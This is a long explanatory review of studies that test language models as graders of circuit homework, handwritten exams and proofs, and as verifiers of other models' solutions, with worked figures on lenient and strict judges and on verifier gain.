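These different standards help explain why one study finds about 7% and the other about 50%. Olympiad problems often require every solution or the largest possible value, so a complete answer must include an argument that nothing else works. Most coursework problems require only a correct calculation of a quantity such as a current or a temperature. The models in the olympiad study are also much older than the best ones in QFT-Bench. Small models may do no better on easier questions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though that count depends on an automatic score and the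 threshold the researchers chose for it.

### The written derivation and the model's computation

Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" in two senses. They can mean that it supports the answer, which a reader can check line by line, or that it describes how the model produced the answer, which the text alone can't establish. Liu and colleagues measured the first kind, but they also suggest that the answers in unfaithful responses may come from memorised knowledge, which is a claim about the second.

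Llama 4 Maverick could plausibly have recalled the Kac determinant, a standard textbook result, but it might also have computed the right entry internally without writing the calculation down. Opus 4.6 may have worked out the signs in an earlier draft and left that part out of its final response. Conversely, a model could recall the determinant, write out the textbook derivation, and receive a perfect faithfulness label.

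An altered version of the problem would provide better evidence. Doubling the second state would make the correct determinant four times as large, or 72 instead of 18 for h = 1 and c = 1. A model that only recalled the usual formula would still give 18. Researchers can also change a line of the model's working and let it continue from there, much as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals. If the final answer stays the same however they change the line, the model probably didn't rely on it.

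For some uses, the written steps matter more than how the model got the answer. Llama 4 Maverick's solution treats 28h² + 8h as equal to 4h(2h + 1), so a student who studies it will learn something false whether the model remembered the determinant or computed it.

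## Marking student homework with the official solution: circuit analysis

Teaching assistants usually mark homework with the instructor's solution beside them. Chen and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave three language models the instructor's solutions and had them comment on real homework from a first course on circuits. The newest of these models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are from spring 2024, so the scores are outdated. The study is still useful because it includes many of the models' mistakes, which the same group later tried to fix.

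The homework dates from autumn 2021 and consists of 283 solutions by 37 students to 119 textbook problems.

### What the models received

The researchers used Mathpix, a program that reads formulas from images, to convert every handwritten solution to LaTeX, a text format for typesetting mathematics, and corrected the results by hand. They gave the models only this text, without the problem statements or circuit diagrams. In trials, GPT-4o had added a resistor that wasn't in a diagram and calculated a current of −1.01 amperes where the correct value was 0.85.

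The official solution therefore gave the model both the right answer and its main clue to what the problem was. The final-answer summary also helped the model identify the problem by listing the requested quantities. The researchers hoped that a mismatch with the summary would prompt the model to look for the student's mistake, too. They didn't test the models without the summary, so how much it helped is unknown. Unlike the variable-based marking in CFE-Bench, this method showed the judge both full derivations.

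The prompt told the model to act as an instructor, stated that the official solution is always correct, and asked about five aspects:

| Aspect | What the model had to decide |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the solution answer the question? |
| Method | Is the method correct? |
| Final answer | Are the final answers correct, given the summary? |
| Arithmetic | Are there any calculation errors? |
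| Units | Are the units of all variables clear and correct throughout? |

Further notes told it to forgive typos, rounding and the difference between decimals and fractions, but never a wrong sign.

Liangliang Chen, the study's first author, had graded the homework as the course's teaching assistant. Chen read all the models' responses and classified each comment on an aspect as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The published scores count only the fully correct comments. On final answers, for example, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each made 238 correct comments out of 283 (84.10%). Of GPT-4o's other 45 comments, 28 were partially correct and 17 were incorrect.

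### Scores by topic

Averaged over the five aspects, GPT-4o scored 88.55%, Llama 3 70B 85.08% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 51.66%. Here are the averages for each topic, in textbook order:

| Topic | Solutions | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantities and elements | 40 | 96.00% | 88.00% | 62.00% |
| Resistive circuits | 63 | 89.52% | 91.73% | 47.62% |
| Operational amplifiers | 28 | 87.86% | 91.43% | 51.43% |
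| Capacitors and inductors | 95 | 86.53% | 80.21% | 49.89% |
| Sinusoidal steady state | 29 | 77.93% | 77.24% | 62.07% |
| Frequency response | 28 | 94.29% | 84.29% | 41.39% |

GPT-4o's scores fall steadily over the first five topics but recover on the last, which builds on the fifth, so later material was not always harder to mark.

Sinusoidal steady-state analysis deals with circuits driven by an alternating source, once the effects of switching it on have died away. Engineers write a voltage such as 5 cos(8*t* + 30°) as a *phasor*, 5∠30°, which keeps only the amplitude and the angle. To add two phasors, they convert each to a complex number (5∠30° becomes 4.33 + 2.5j, where j is the square root of −1), add these, and convert the sum back to a cosine. Chen and colleagues suspect that these conversions made the topic difficult for the models.

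The conjecture is plausible, but the scores for the separate aspects only partly support it. GPT-4o's score for arithmetic was 7.5 points lower on this topic than overall, which fits. But its score for final answers, which a failed conversion should affect most, was 82.76%, close to its overall 84.10%. The largest drops were in completeness, from 89.05% overall to 68.97%, and in units, from 90.46% to 68.97%. In one published example, GPT-4o called a solution incomplete partly because its answer was wrong. The researchers count a wrong answer as complete, but they didn't include this rule in the prompt.

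Comparisons with other topics and models don't settle the question either. Frequency response also uses complex numbers, but its answers seldom have to be converted back to cosines. That topic may also have been easier because the researchers didn't ask the models to assess Bode plots, the graphs that students draw for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, had its best score on the sinusoidal problems. There were only 29 solutions to those problems, so the Wilson interval for GPT-4o's completeness score on them runs from 51% to 83%.

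A direct test would give the model the same student solution twice, once with the answer as a phasor and once as a cosine. If the model marked only the cosine version badly, the conversion would be the cause.

### Correct work that GPT-4o rejected

Nearly all the published examples of GPT-4o's mistakes are false negatives. In many of them, the student's answer was equivalent to the official one. GPT-4o marked a resistance of −16/6 ohms wrong because the official answer was −8/3, the same fraction in lowest terms. Another student calculated an electricity cost of 26.4 cents. GPT-4o's feedback stated that this equals $0.264, the official answer, but still marked a units error. GPT-4o also rejected √74 as an amplitude because the official solution had 8.602, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore rounding. A computer algebra system could quickly confirm the resistance and the amplitude.

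The official solution can also lead a judge to criticize other valid methods. One problem required the *Thévenin resistance*, the single resistance that can stand in for part of a circuit. The official solution used the voltage with the terminals open and the current with them joined. A student instead applied Kirchhoff's current law, under which the currents flowing into a junction add up to zero. This method also works, but GPT-4o described it as unclear and potentially confusing.

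In another case, the official solution gave the currents i₁ and i₂ as −2 and −3 amperes, while the student had 3 and 2. The student had swapped the two names and counted the opposite direction as positive. Chen and colleagues list this as a failure to recognise different notation. The prompt had told the model to accept different variable names, but the model had neither the problem statement nor the diagram. It therefore had little information about which current each name stood for, and the error may be partly due to the test. The researchers suggest specifying the names in future problem statements.

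Llama 3 70B made similar mistakes, but it also overlooked real faults. When a student left out one of the powers that a problem asked for, it called the solution complete. It praised another student for correctly using kilohms and microfarads, which the student had never mentioned.

GPT-4o sometimes noticed errors that the original human grading had missed. The dataset lists student 21's solution to an amplifier problem as correct in all five aspects. The final answers are right, but the working doesn't support them, because one equation wrongly assumes that no current flows out of the amplifier. GPT-4o pointed this out, and the researchers agree that the equation is wrong.

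### How a lenient judge can score well

Llama 3 70B did better than GPT-4o at marking method (98.23% to 95.75%) and completeness (92.93% to 89.05%) but much worse at marking units (72.07% to 90.46%). Chen and colleagues explain that Llama tends to mark whatever students do as correct, while GPT-4o is stricter. Most students used a correct method and finished the problem, so Llama's marks were usually right on those criteria. Students left out units more often, so Llama was often wrong to mark them as correct.

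The effect is easy to calculate. If *p* is the share of solutions that are sound in some aspect, and *n* and *f* are again the judge's rates of wrongly failing sound work and wrongly passing faulty work, the judge is right in

*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

of all cases. Suppose a lenient judge faults only 1% of sound work but passes 80% of faulty work, while a stricter judge gets 10% of each wrong:

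| Share of sound solutions | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 60% | 67% | 90% |

The lenient judge misses four out of five errors, yet it still scores higher when nearly all the work is correct. These numbers are invented, but the real scores show a similar pattern.

To detect this, readers would need to know how many of the 283 solutions had a real fault in each aspect, how many of those faults each model caught, and how much correct work it rejected. The study gives none of these figures. Later work on physics suggests that they matter: Donaldson and colleagues found that models marked perfect handwritten solutions with almost no error but made systematic errors on imperfect ones. In a class where most students do well, such a model will have high average accuracy, but its errors will fall mostly on the students who need help.

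The scores also depend on one person's judgment of what counts as a correct comment. No second rater checked the classifications, and borderline cases must have been common, such as when a model accepted an answer but criticized its format. Outsiders can't repeat the rating because the students had not signed a consent form allowing the researchers to share the data.

### Hints built from known mistakes

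In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues changed how they prompted GPT-4o in three ways. They split the single prompt into four, one for both final answers and arithmetic, and one each for completeness, method and units. They added a short description of the problem and its diagram, and the general method to expect. They also added hints to prevent the mistakes they had seen, such as a reminder that a wrong answer can still be complete.

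With the new prompts, the number of correct responses on 87 solutions from the two entry-level topics rose from 65 (74.71%) to 85 (97.70%). A response counted as correct only if it was right in every aspect. Only two responses were wrong with the new prompts, so at most two can have got worse, and chance is not a realistic explanation for the improvement.

It's much less certain that the new prompts would do as well on other homework. The paper describes only one set of data, the 283 solutions that had revealed the mistakes, and mentions no separate test set. Some hints even contain the answers to problems in the textbook's first chapter, which is part of the material tested. One is that 26.4 cents equals 0.264 dollars, and another is that 3333.33 is equivalent to 3.33 × 10³. The researchers also made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the hints contributed.

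The researchers reran 13 of GPT-4o's known mistakes and count 11 as fixed, though some of the repaired examples still have problems. In the electricity problem, GPT-4o no longer complained about cents. It now said that the student had used 12 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the given rate. But 2.2 kilowatt-hours at 12 cents each cost 26.4 cents, the official answer, so the student must have used the right rate. GPT-4o now told the student with −16/6 ohms to double-check the division because the result should simplify to a different fraction. The researchers apparently count this reply as fixed, but a student could easily take it to mean the answer is wrong.

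One hint tells the model to assume that the method is valid whenever the final answer is correct. This protects students who use an unusual method, like the one who used Kirchhoff's current law. But a model that followed the hint would also accept iR² as a formula for power when it happens to give the right answer, and would no longer have a reason to question student 21's equation.

The cleaner way to test such a system is to stop changing it and then try it on new work. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues did this at the University of Ljubljana in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They developed their prompts on weekly quizzes in one course, froze them after week nine, and then graded a quiz from a different course. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the grades differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average. Without the reference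 solution, the grades were less accurate and too generous. The test was small, with three questions and a class of about 15 students.

The Georgia Tech group built a homework tutor for its circuit course. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper, reports that 90.9% of responses to a student survey expressed satisfaction with the tutor. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the tutor's accuracy, because students who can't solve a problem may not notice when the feedback on it is wrong.

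### From typed text to handwriting

Converting homework to LaTeX by hand is too slow for a real course. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on images of 1,334 handwritten solutions that 29 students wrote for 62 circuit problems in spring 2025. One model transcribes the image and describes any diagram. GPT-5.1 then grades the transcription using the problem, the reference solution and a list of mark deductions for that problem.

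Experts also corrected transcriptions of 513 of the solutions line by line, so the researchers could separate reading errors from grading errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview read the solutions most accurately, but still misread something in 37.62% of them. Only 7.60% of its misreadings affected the grade, because many concerned details that no deduction depended on. A grading score therefore doesn't reflect most reading errors, which could still cause problems for a tutor that has to discuss the student's diagram.

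The researchers compared each grading report with an expert's at three levels: whether the solution has any fault, which kinds of fault it has, and exactly how many points to deduct for each. About 72% of the solutions were correct. If this means the expert deducted nothing from them, a grader that never deducts a point would agree with the expert on 72% of solutions at all three levels. The last row of the table shows this baseline.

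| Reader and grader | Any fault | Kinds of fault | Exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant, reading and grading | 83.63% | 82.46% | 81.29% |
| Experts' transcription, graded by GPT-5.1 | 89.47% | 78.36% | 74.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, graded by GPT-5.1 | 87.91% | 78.17% | 74.27% |
| GPT-5.1, graded by GPT-5.1 | 77.78% | 65.50% | 61.99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, graded by GPT-5.1 | 75.05% | 61.01% | 56.92% |
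| No deductions for anyone | 72.12% | 72.12% | 72.12% |

The 74% result is much weaker than it sounds. On exact deductions, GPT-5.1 scores only about two points above a grader that does nothing, even with a perfect transcription, and it scores well below that grader with transcriptions from the weaker readers. GPT-5.1 isn't useless, though, since it often found a real fault but deducted a different amount for it.

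GPT-5.1 was better than the teaching assistant at noticing that something was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the assistant was lenient. But the assistant was far better at deciding how much to deduct. When GPT-5.1 worked from the experts' transcription, it and the expert both found a fault but deducted differently in 15% of all solutions, compared with 2.3% for the assistant and the expert. Only 28% of the solutions had any fault, so GPT-5.1 and the expert disagreed about the deduction for more than half of the faulty solutions they both caught. Part of the assistant's advantage may come from knowing the course's customs, which a list of deductions can't fully spell out.

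Sun and colleagues then looked for typical misreadings in the 513 solutions and used them to recheck the grading of the other 821. The system searched each solution that had lost points for these misreadings, sent doubtful cases to a teaching assistant and regraded the rest. With GPT-5.1 as the reader, agreement on exact deductions rose from 66.87% to 75.76%, and people had to grade only 4.4% of the solutions. The 821 solutions came from different students, so this result is better evidence than the 97.70%, though the 62 problems were the same. The system rechecks only solutions that have lost points, so it can't find faults in those that got full marks in the first round.

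*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) avoids the problem of mostly correct work. It used 1,752 handwritten scripts from four mathematics entrance exams for engineering programmes in Belgium. Human graders had given average marks between 40% and 51%, so a judge that gave every script full marks would have been off by about half the scale or more. Gemini 3.8 Flash differed from the human marks by 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale on average. A smaller open model was more lenient.

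Their method gives the judge fewer decisions to make than a list of deductions does. Each question has several criteria with fixed points, and the model works directly from the image to decide only whether the student has met each one. An ordinary program adds up the points. In a sample question worth 8 points, the student takes the square root of cos²(2*x*) = 1/3 but omits the negative root, losing the 2 points for that case and keeping the other 6. The researchers adjusted the criteria using at most five sample scripts per question, so they can't have tuned them to most of the exams. These results are good evidence that a recent model can mark routine mathematics much as the graders did, though they don't cover circuit diagrams.

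### When the student's route differs from the official one

The official solution can mislead a judge more seriously on proofs than on calculations, because proofs allow more freedom. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, took 30 submissions for the hardest proof question on an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on o3-mini graded each one. The system had the instructor's solution and chose from the same rubric as the assistants.

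When grading the quality of the solutions, the two assistants chose the same rubric item in 86.67% of cases. The model agreed with the graduate assistant in 67.33% of cases and with the undergraduate assistant in 62.67%. The question had five parts that built on each other. The model agreed with the graduate assistant every time on the first part, but with each assistant only a third of the time on the last part, where the assistants agreed with each other in 93.33% of cases.

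The model usually found real mistakes but penalized them too harshly. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course didn't require, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. GPT-4o had the same trouble with the Thévenin resistance. The study covers a single question and a model from early 2025, so the exact rates won't carry over to other courses or newer models.

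The model's comments were better received than its grades. Thirteen other assistants ranked feedback without knowing who had written it. When both assistants had written comments, the thirteen ranked the model's first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option, but last in 23. They found the model's feedback thorough on work with major errors and long-winded on work that was nearly right.

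### Doing without an official solution

An instructor using any of these circuit systems has to prepare a worked solution for every problem. To save that work, the Georgia Tech group tried having a model write the solutions from the problem text and diagram. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 66 of 83 course problems (79.52%).

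Most of its 17 failures came from misreading the diagram. It reversed the polarity of a source in six, got the direction of a current wrong in five, and misread how the parts were connected in two. Errors in the analysis itself contributed to only five failures, one of which also involved a reversed source.

The researchers added two checks. An image-recognition program crops each source from the diagram, and Gemini rereads the polarity from the cropped image, which it does much more reliably than from the full diagram. Gemini also translates its description of the circuit into a file for ngspice, a circuit simulator, which computes the answer independently of Gemini's algebra. If the two answers differ, both solutions are attempted again, and a person can intervene if the answers still differ. This procedure solved 81 of the 83 problems (97.59%).

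The researchers also tested the method on 43 problems from another textbook, where accuracy rose from 58.14% to 83.72%. About one solution in six was still wrong, so an instructor would have to check the solutions before using them as an answer key.

The simulator can't catch every error. On one of the 83 course problems, Gemini misread the diagram and passed the same wrong circuit to ngspice. Its answer agreed with the simulator's, so the procedure accepted a wrong solution.

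## Whether a model can judge another model's solution

Like the simulator, a language model that checks a solution without an answer key can miss an error because it may repeat the solver's mistake.

One such case comes from ControlBench, a set of 147 undergraduate problems in control engineering, which deals with systems such as a car's cruise control. In *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering*, Kevian, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Opus how the output of a system with the transfer function 2(s + 1)/(s + 2) changes after the input jumps from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 1 + e^(−2t), but Claude answered 2 − 2e^(−2t) and put its confidence at 95%. When asked to check its work, it nearly always gave the same formula, sometimes through different faulty reasoning.

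A judge with the reference answer can reject Claude's formula by comparing values at t = 0, where the reference gives 2 and Claude's formula gives 0. A verifier has no reference, so it has to redo the derivation or know that this system's output jumps to 2 immediately. A good record as a judge is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do as a verifier. In the test by Yan and colleagues, nearly all the models gave worse verdicts without the reference answer.

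In an earlier comparison, *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) had models look for mistakes in solutions to high-school competition problems, with and without a reference solution. On one set of solutions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 30 of 63 error-free ones without the reference and 49 of 63 with it. It accepted about 10% of the faulty ones without the reference and 9% with it. With the reference, then, it wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions but was hardly better at detecting faulty ones. When the researchers presented 270 correct reference solutions as student work, GPT-4 Turbo reported a mistake in 161 of them. PaLM 2 Medium reported none, but it never reported a mistake in faulty solutions either.

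### Judges of university mathematics

Two rates describe a judge or a verifier. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Both rates are low for a strict judge and high for a lenient one.

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), in *U-MATH*, measured these rates on university mathematics, using a set of 1,100 previously unpublished problems from a teaching platform. They chose 271 that looked hard to mark and collected solutions to each from four models. The resulting 1,084 marking tasks are called µ-MATH. The platform's software compared the final answers with the reference answers. It could not confirm a match for about 40% of the solutions, so mathematicians labelled those by hand.

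One integral shows why software alone was not enough to check answers. The reference answer is equivalent to cot⁶(10x)/63 + cot⁴(10x)/42, and a model's answer is equivalent to csc⁶(10x)/63 − csc⁴(10x)/42. They differ by 1/126 for every x. Both are correct because an indefinite integral can include any constant, but a program that subtracts one from the other and checks for zero would reject the model's answer.

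The judges received the problem, the reference answer and the whole solution. The table shows how well six of them judged solutions, next to their own scores for solving U-MATH's text problems.

| Judge | Own score as solver | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 11.4% |
| o3-mini | 92.8% | 89.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 77.3% | 7.8% |
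| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.2% | 89.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 68.7% | 80.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.5% |

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are out of date, but they still show that skill at solving does not predict skill at judging very well. Qwen2.5-Math solved far more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the two judged solutions about equally well, with macro F1 scores of 74.0% and 74.8% respectively. Macro F1, the benchmark's main measure, is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often a verdict is right with how many of the solutions that deserve that verdict receive it.

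The judge models made opposite kinds of mistakes. In one task, a solver left part of a derivative as a sum of three fractions, which the reference answer combined into one. Claude rejected the solution because the expressions looked different, though both equal 101/30 at x = 1. Qwen2.5-Math combined the fractions and correctly accepted the answer. Chernyshev and colleagues suggest that strict judges stay close to the reference answer, while lenient judges follow the solution through long calculations, which helps with unfamiliar forms but also leads them to accept errors.

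At the rates in the table, a solver that is right 60% of the time would score 42% on a leaderboard with Claude as the judge and 62% with Qwen2.5-Math.

Those rates apply only to problems that are hard to mark. When o3-mini marked the whole of U-MATH, o1 scored 93.1% on the text problems. It could not have scored that high if o3-mini accepted only 89% of correct solutions there too, so ordinary problems must be easier to judge.

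The instructions given to judges also affected how well they performed. Telling them to extract the answer, transform it and then compare it, instead of giving a general request to think step by step, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score from 69.8% to 81.5%. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 68.2% to 61.0%, partly because that model failed to reach a verdict more often. The change made little difference to reasoning models.

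### Strict and lenient judges in the sciences

Two benchmarks from 2025 are called VerifyBench. One is by Yan and colleagues, and the other is *VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains*, by Li, Li and colleagues. The verifiers in the second receive the reference answer, so they are judges in the sense used here. This benchmark has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. Each comes with one long response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. Forty-five percent of the responses were correct.

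In one physics question, the solver has to find the path of a particle that starts at rest at x = 10 and accelerates steadily. The reference answer is y = 2x/3 − 20/3. QwQ-32B wrote x = 3y/2 + 10, which is the same line, so a judge has to rearrange one of the equations to see that they match.

Li and colleagues compared general language models with models trained specifically to compare answers. They report each judge's accuracy and the share of correct responses it accepted. These figures and the 45% imply an approximate false positive rate.

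| Judge | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained for marking | 90.0% | 85.5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 83.5% | 93.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, general, with room to reason | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% |

The first two rows fit the researchers' conclusion that specially trained judges are strict and general models lenient. xVerify-8B accepted only 55.8% of the correct responses in mathematics, compared with 92.7% in physics. But Qwen3-14B, a general model, was slightly more accurate overall than xVerify-8B and rejected far fewer correct responses, so a general model can judge at least as accurately as a specially trained one.

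A judge's strictness also depends on the test set-up. The Qwen2.5-7B result comes from a test that limited the judge to eight tokens, enough for little more than a verdict. With 4,000 tokens, the same model accepted only 75.9% of the correct responses, and its implied false positive rate fell to about 12%. Correcting a benchmark score for the judge's errors therefore requires error rates measured with the same model, prompt and token limit.

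### Proofs without a final answer

A judge of a proof has no numerical answer to check. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 272 proof problems from ten fields, at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Proofs are scored from 0 to 1 and pass at 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the presentation. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

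Seven models then graded the same proofs using a rubric for each problem. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was also one of the five solvers. GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted the rubrics, and the experts had revised them. A rubric lists what a good proof must contain, but the judge still has to decide whether each step follows, so grading these proofs is closer to verification than marking a numerical answer is.

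The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The published rates for three of the judges are below, with rounded figures calculated from them.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Flawed proofs passed | Verdicts that differ from the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 12.3% | 39.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 9% | 38.0% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 2% | 74.8% | 26% |

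Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as closest to the experts on overall pass rate. Its pass rate is only 4.5 points above theirs, but about a fifth of its individual verdicts are wrong. The errors partly cancel in the pass rate because it fails some correct solutions and passes some incorrect ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is slightly further from the experts', but its individual verdicts are more accurate.

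All three are lenient, since even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Earlier studies of olympiad proofs, which Gonzalez and colleagues review, also found that models overrate plausible-looking proofs. Appearance explains a little of the leniency here. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17).

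The judges' bias varied by field. On average, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were 0.36 too high in combinatorics, and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores that were 0.14 too low in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models overrate rigorous-looking arguments in combinatorics and, in complex analysis, mark solutions down for omitting routine steps that experts are happy to skip.

Differences between fields in the share of sound proofs could produce much the same pattern. Many of the combinatorics proofs were wrong (Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%), while the solvers did very well in complex analysis. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates in every field would pass 54% of proofs where 30% are sound, and 85% where 95% are sound. It would look lenient in the first field and harsh in the second, even though its error rates were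 the same in both. The error rates for each field would show how much of the bias is real.

More detailed instructions did not make GPT-5.2 Pro's scores agree more closely with the experts'. A stricter rubric required it to penalise the use of advanced theorems that a student in the course could not simply assume. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69 under the normal rubric and 0.67 under the strict one. The experts had used only the normal rubric, so following the strict one should, if anything, have lowered the correlation. The small drop suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro made little use of the extra instructions.

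### What a verifier's approval is worth

A verifier is useful if the solutions it accepts are more often correct than the solver's output as a whole. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference the *verifier gain*. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

accuracy of accepted solutions = *a* · TPR / (*a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR)

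gain = accuracy of accepted solutions − *a*.

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones helps a solver with 60% accuracy more than one with 95% accuracy. Out of 100 solutions from the first solver, the verifier accepts on average 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points. Out of 100 from the second, it accepts on average 85.5 correct solutions and 1.5 wrong ones, which raises accuracy to about 98%, a gain of only 3 points.

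The verifier is equally good in both cases, but the stronger solver has few errors for it to remove. The verifier is three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so its acceptance triples the odds that a solution is correct, from 3:2 to 9:2 for the weaker solver and from 19:1 to 57:1 for the stronger one.

A verifier's accuracy can therefore be misleading, as it can for the lenient judges of homework. A verifier that accepted every solution from the stronger solver would be right 95% of the time but have a gain of zero.

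The verifier's usefulness also depends on what happens to the solutions it rejects. If the user leaves those problems unanswered, the weaker solver's accuracy of 82% applies to only 66 of the 100 problems, and the verifier has rejected six correct solutions. The solver could instead retry each rejected problem until the verifier accepts an attempt. This also gives 82%, now on all 100 problems, but only if the solver has the same 60% chance on every problem. If it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong solution to each of the 40, and the final accuracy is still 60%.

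Real solvers fall in between. Lu and colleagues tried the method with 144 solver-verifier combinations, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The calculated gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly after ten attempts than after three. The calculated gain is therefore a good way to compare verifiers, though the actual improvement may be smaller than the formula predicts.

### Checking one's own work, a relative's and a stranger's

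Lu and colleagues used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After learning to predict text, 21 of them were trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. These 21 belong to four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. The other 16 were base models without that further training, and the researchers counted them as separate families.

Their nine datasets fall into three groups:

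- **Mathematics:** GSM8K's school word problems and AIME competition problems.
- **Puzzles and computation:** Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, small logic puzzles of a type called 3SAT, and products of two 4 × 4 matrices.
- **Knowledge:** GPQA, the science and social science parts of the exam collection MMLU, and a set of common-sense questions.

None of these is engineering coursework. Each verifier saw the problem and the solver's response, reasoned about it and declared it correct or incorrect. The researchers graded the response by its final answer alone, using exact matching or the rules of the puzzle, but they also asked the verifier whether the reasoning was sound. A verifier that rightly rejected a correct answer because the reasoning didn't support it would therefore have counted as wrong.

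One study compared models checking their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. Gains from checking were smallest for a model's own solutions and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families, but more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

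Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked its work, but the difference between the families is large. If the models do check themselves while solving, another check by the same model may find little.

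Comparing base models with their further-trained versions gave a similar result. The extra training made both the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 families more useful for checking other families' solutions but less useful for checking their own. It also improved Qwen3's accuracy as a solver by 35.4% on average and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. When a strong model checks its own work, the solver is strong too, whereas solvers from other families are mostly weaker and leave more room for improvement. The verifier that adds 22 points to a solver with 60% accuracy adds only 12 points to one with 80%, even if it treats their solutions the same way. The higher false positive rate is better evidence of a real bias, because it doesn't depend on the number of errors. It could still depend on the kind of error, since a strong solver's errors may be harder for any verifier to spot.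 A fairer comparison would match each model with an unrelated solver of equal accuracy that fails on similar problems.

ControlBench tested self-checking in a way that can overstate its benefit. Kevian and colleagues asked models to check only the answers they had already marked wrong, so the scores could not fall. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 58.5% to 68.7%, GPT-4's from 45.6% to 47.6% and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's from 34.0% to 38.8%. A user without the correct answers wouldn't know which responses to send back. Claude corrected 15 of its 61 wrong answers, but if it had been asked to check all 147 and had changed 15 of the 86 correct ones (17%) to wrong ones, its score would not have changed.

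### Errors that similar models share

Similar models learn from similar text and can learn to make the same mistakes. To see how this affects a verifier, suppose it solves each problem itself and accepts a solution if the final answers match. The solver and the verifier are each right on 80% of problems, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The two verifiers below differ only in how often they fail on the same problems as the solver.

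| | Unrelated verifier | Similar verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fails where the solver fails | 20% | 80% |
| Accepts correct solutions | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong solutions | 10% | 40% |
| Gives the right verdict | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy of accepted solutions | 97% | 90% |

The similar verifier gives the right verdict more often but is still less useful. It accepts nearly all of the solver's correct work, but also four times as many of the solver's mistakes. These numbers are invented, but Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. They represented the meaning of each solution as a numerical vector and measured how close two models' solutions were. The closer the solver and the verifier were, the more wrong solutions the verifier accepted. Across families, the verifier's gain also fell as similarity rose.

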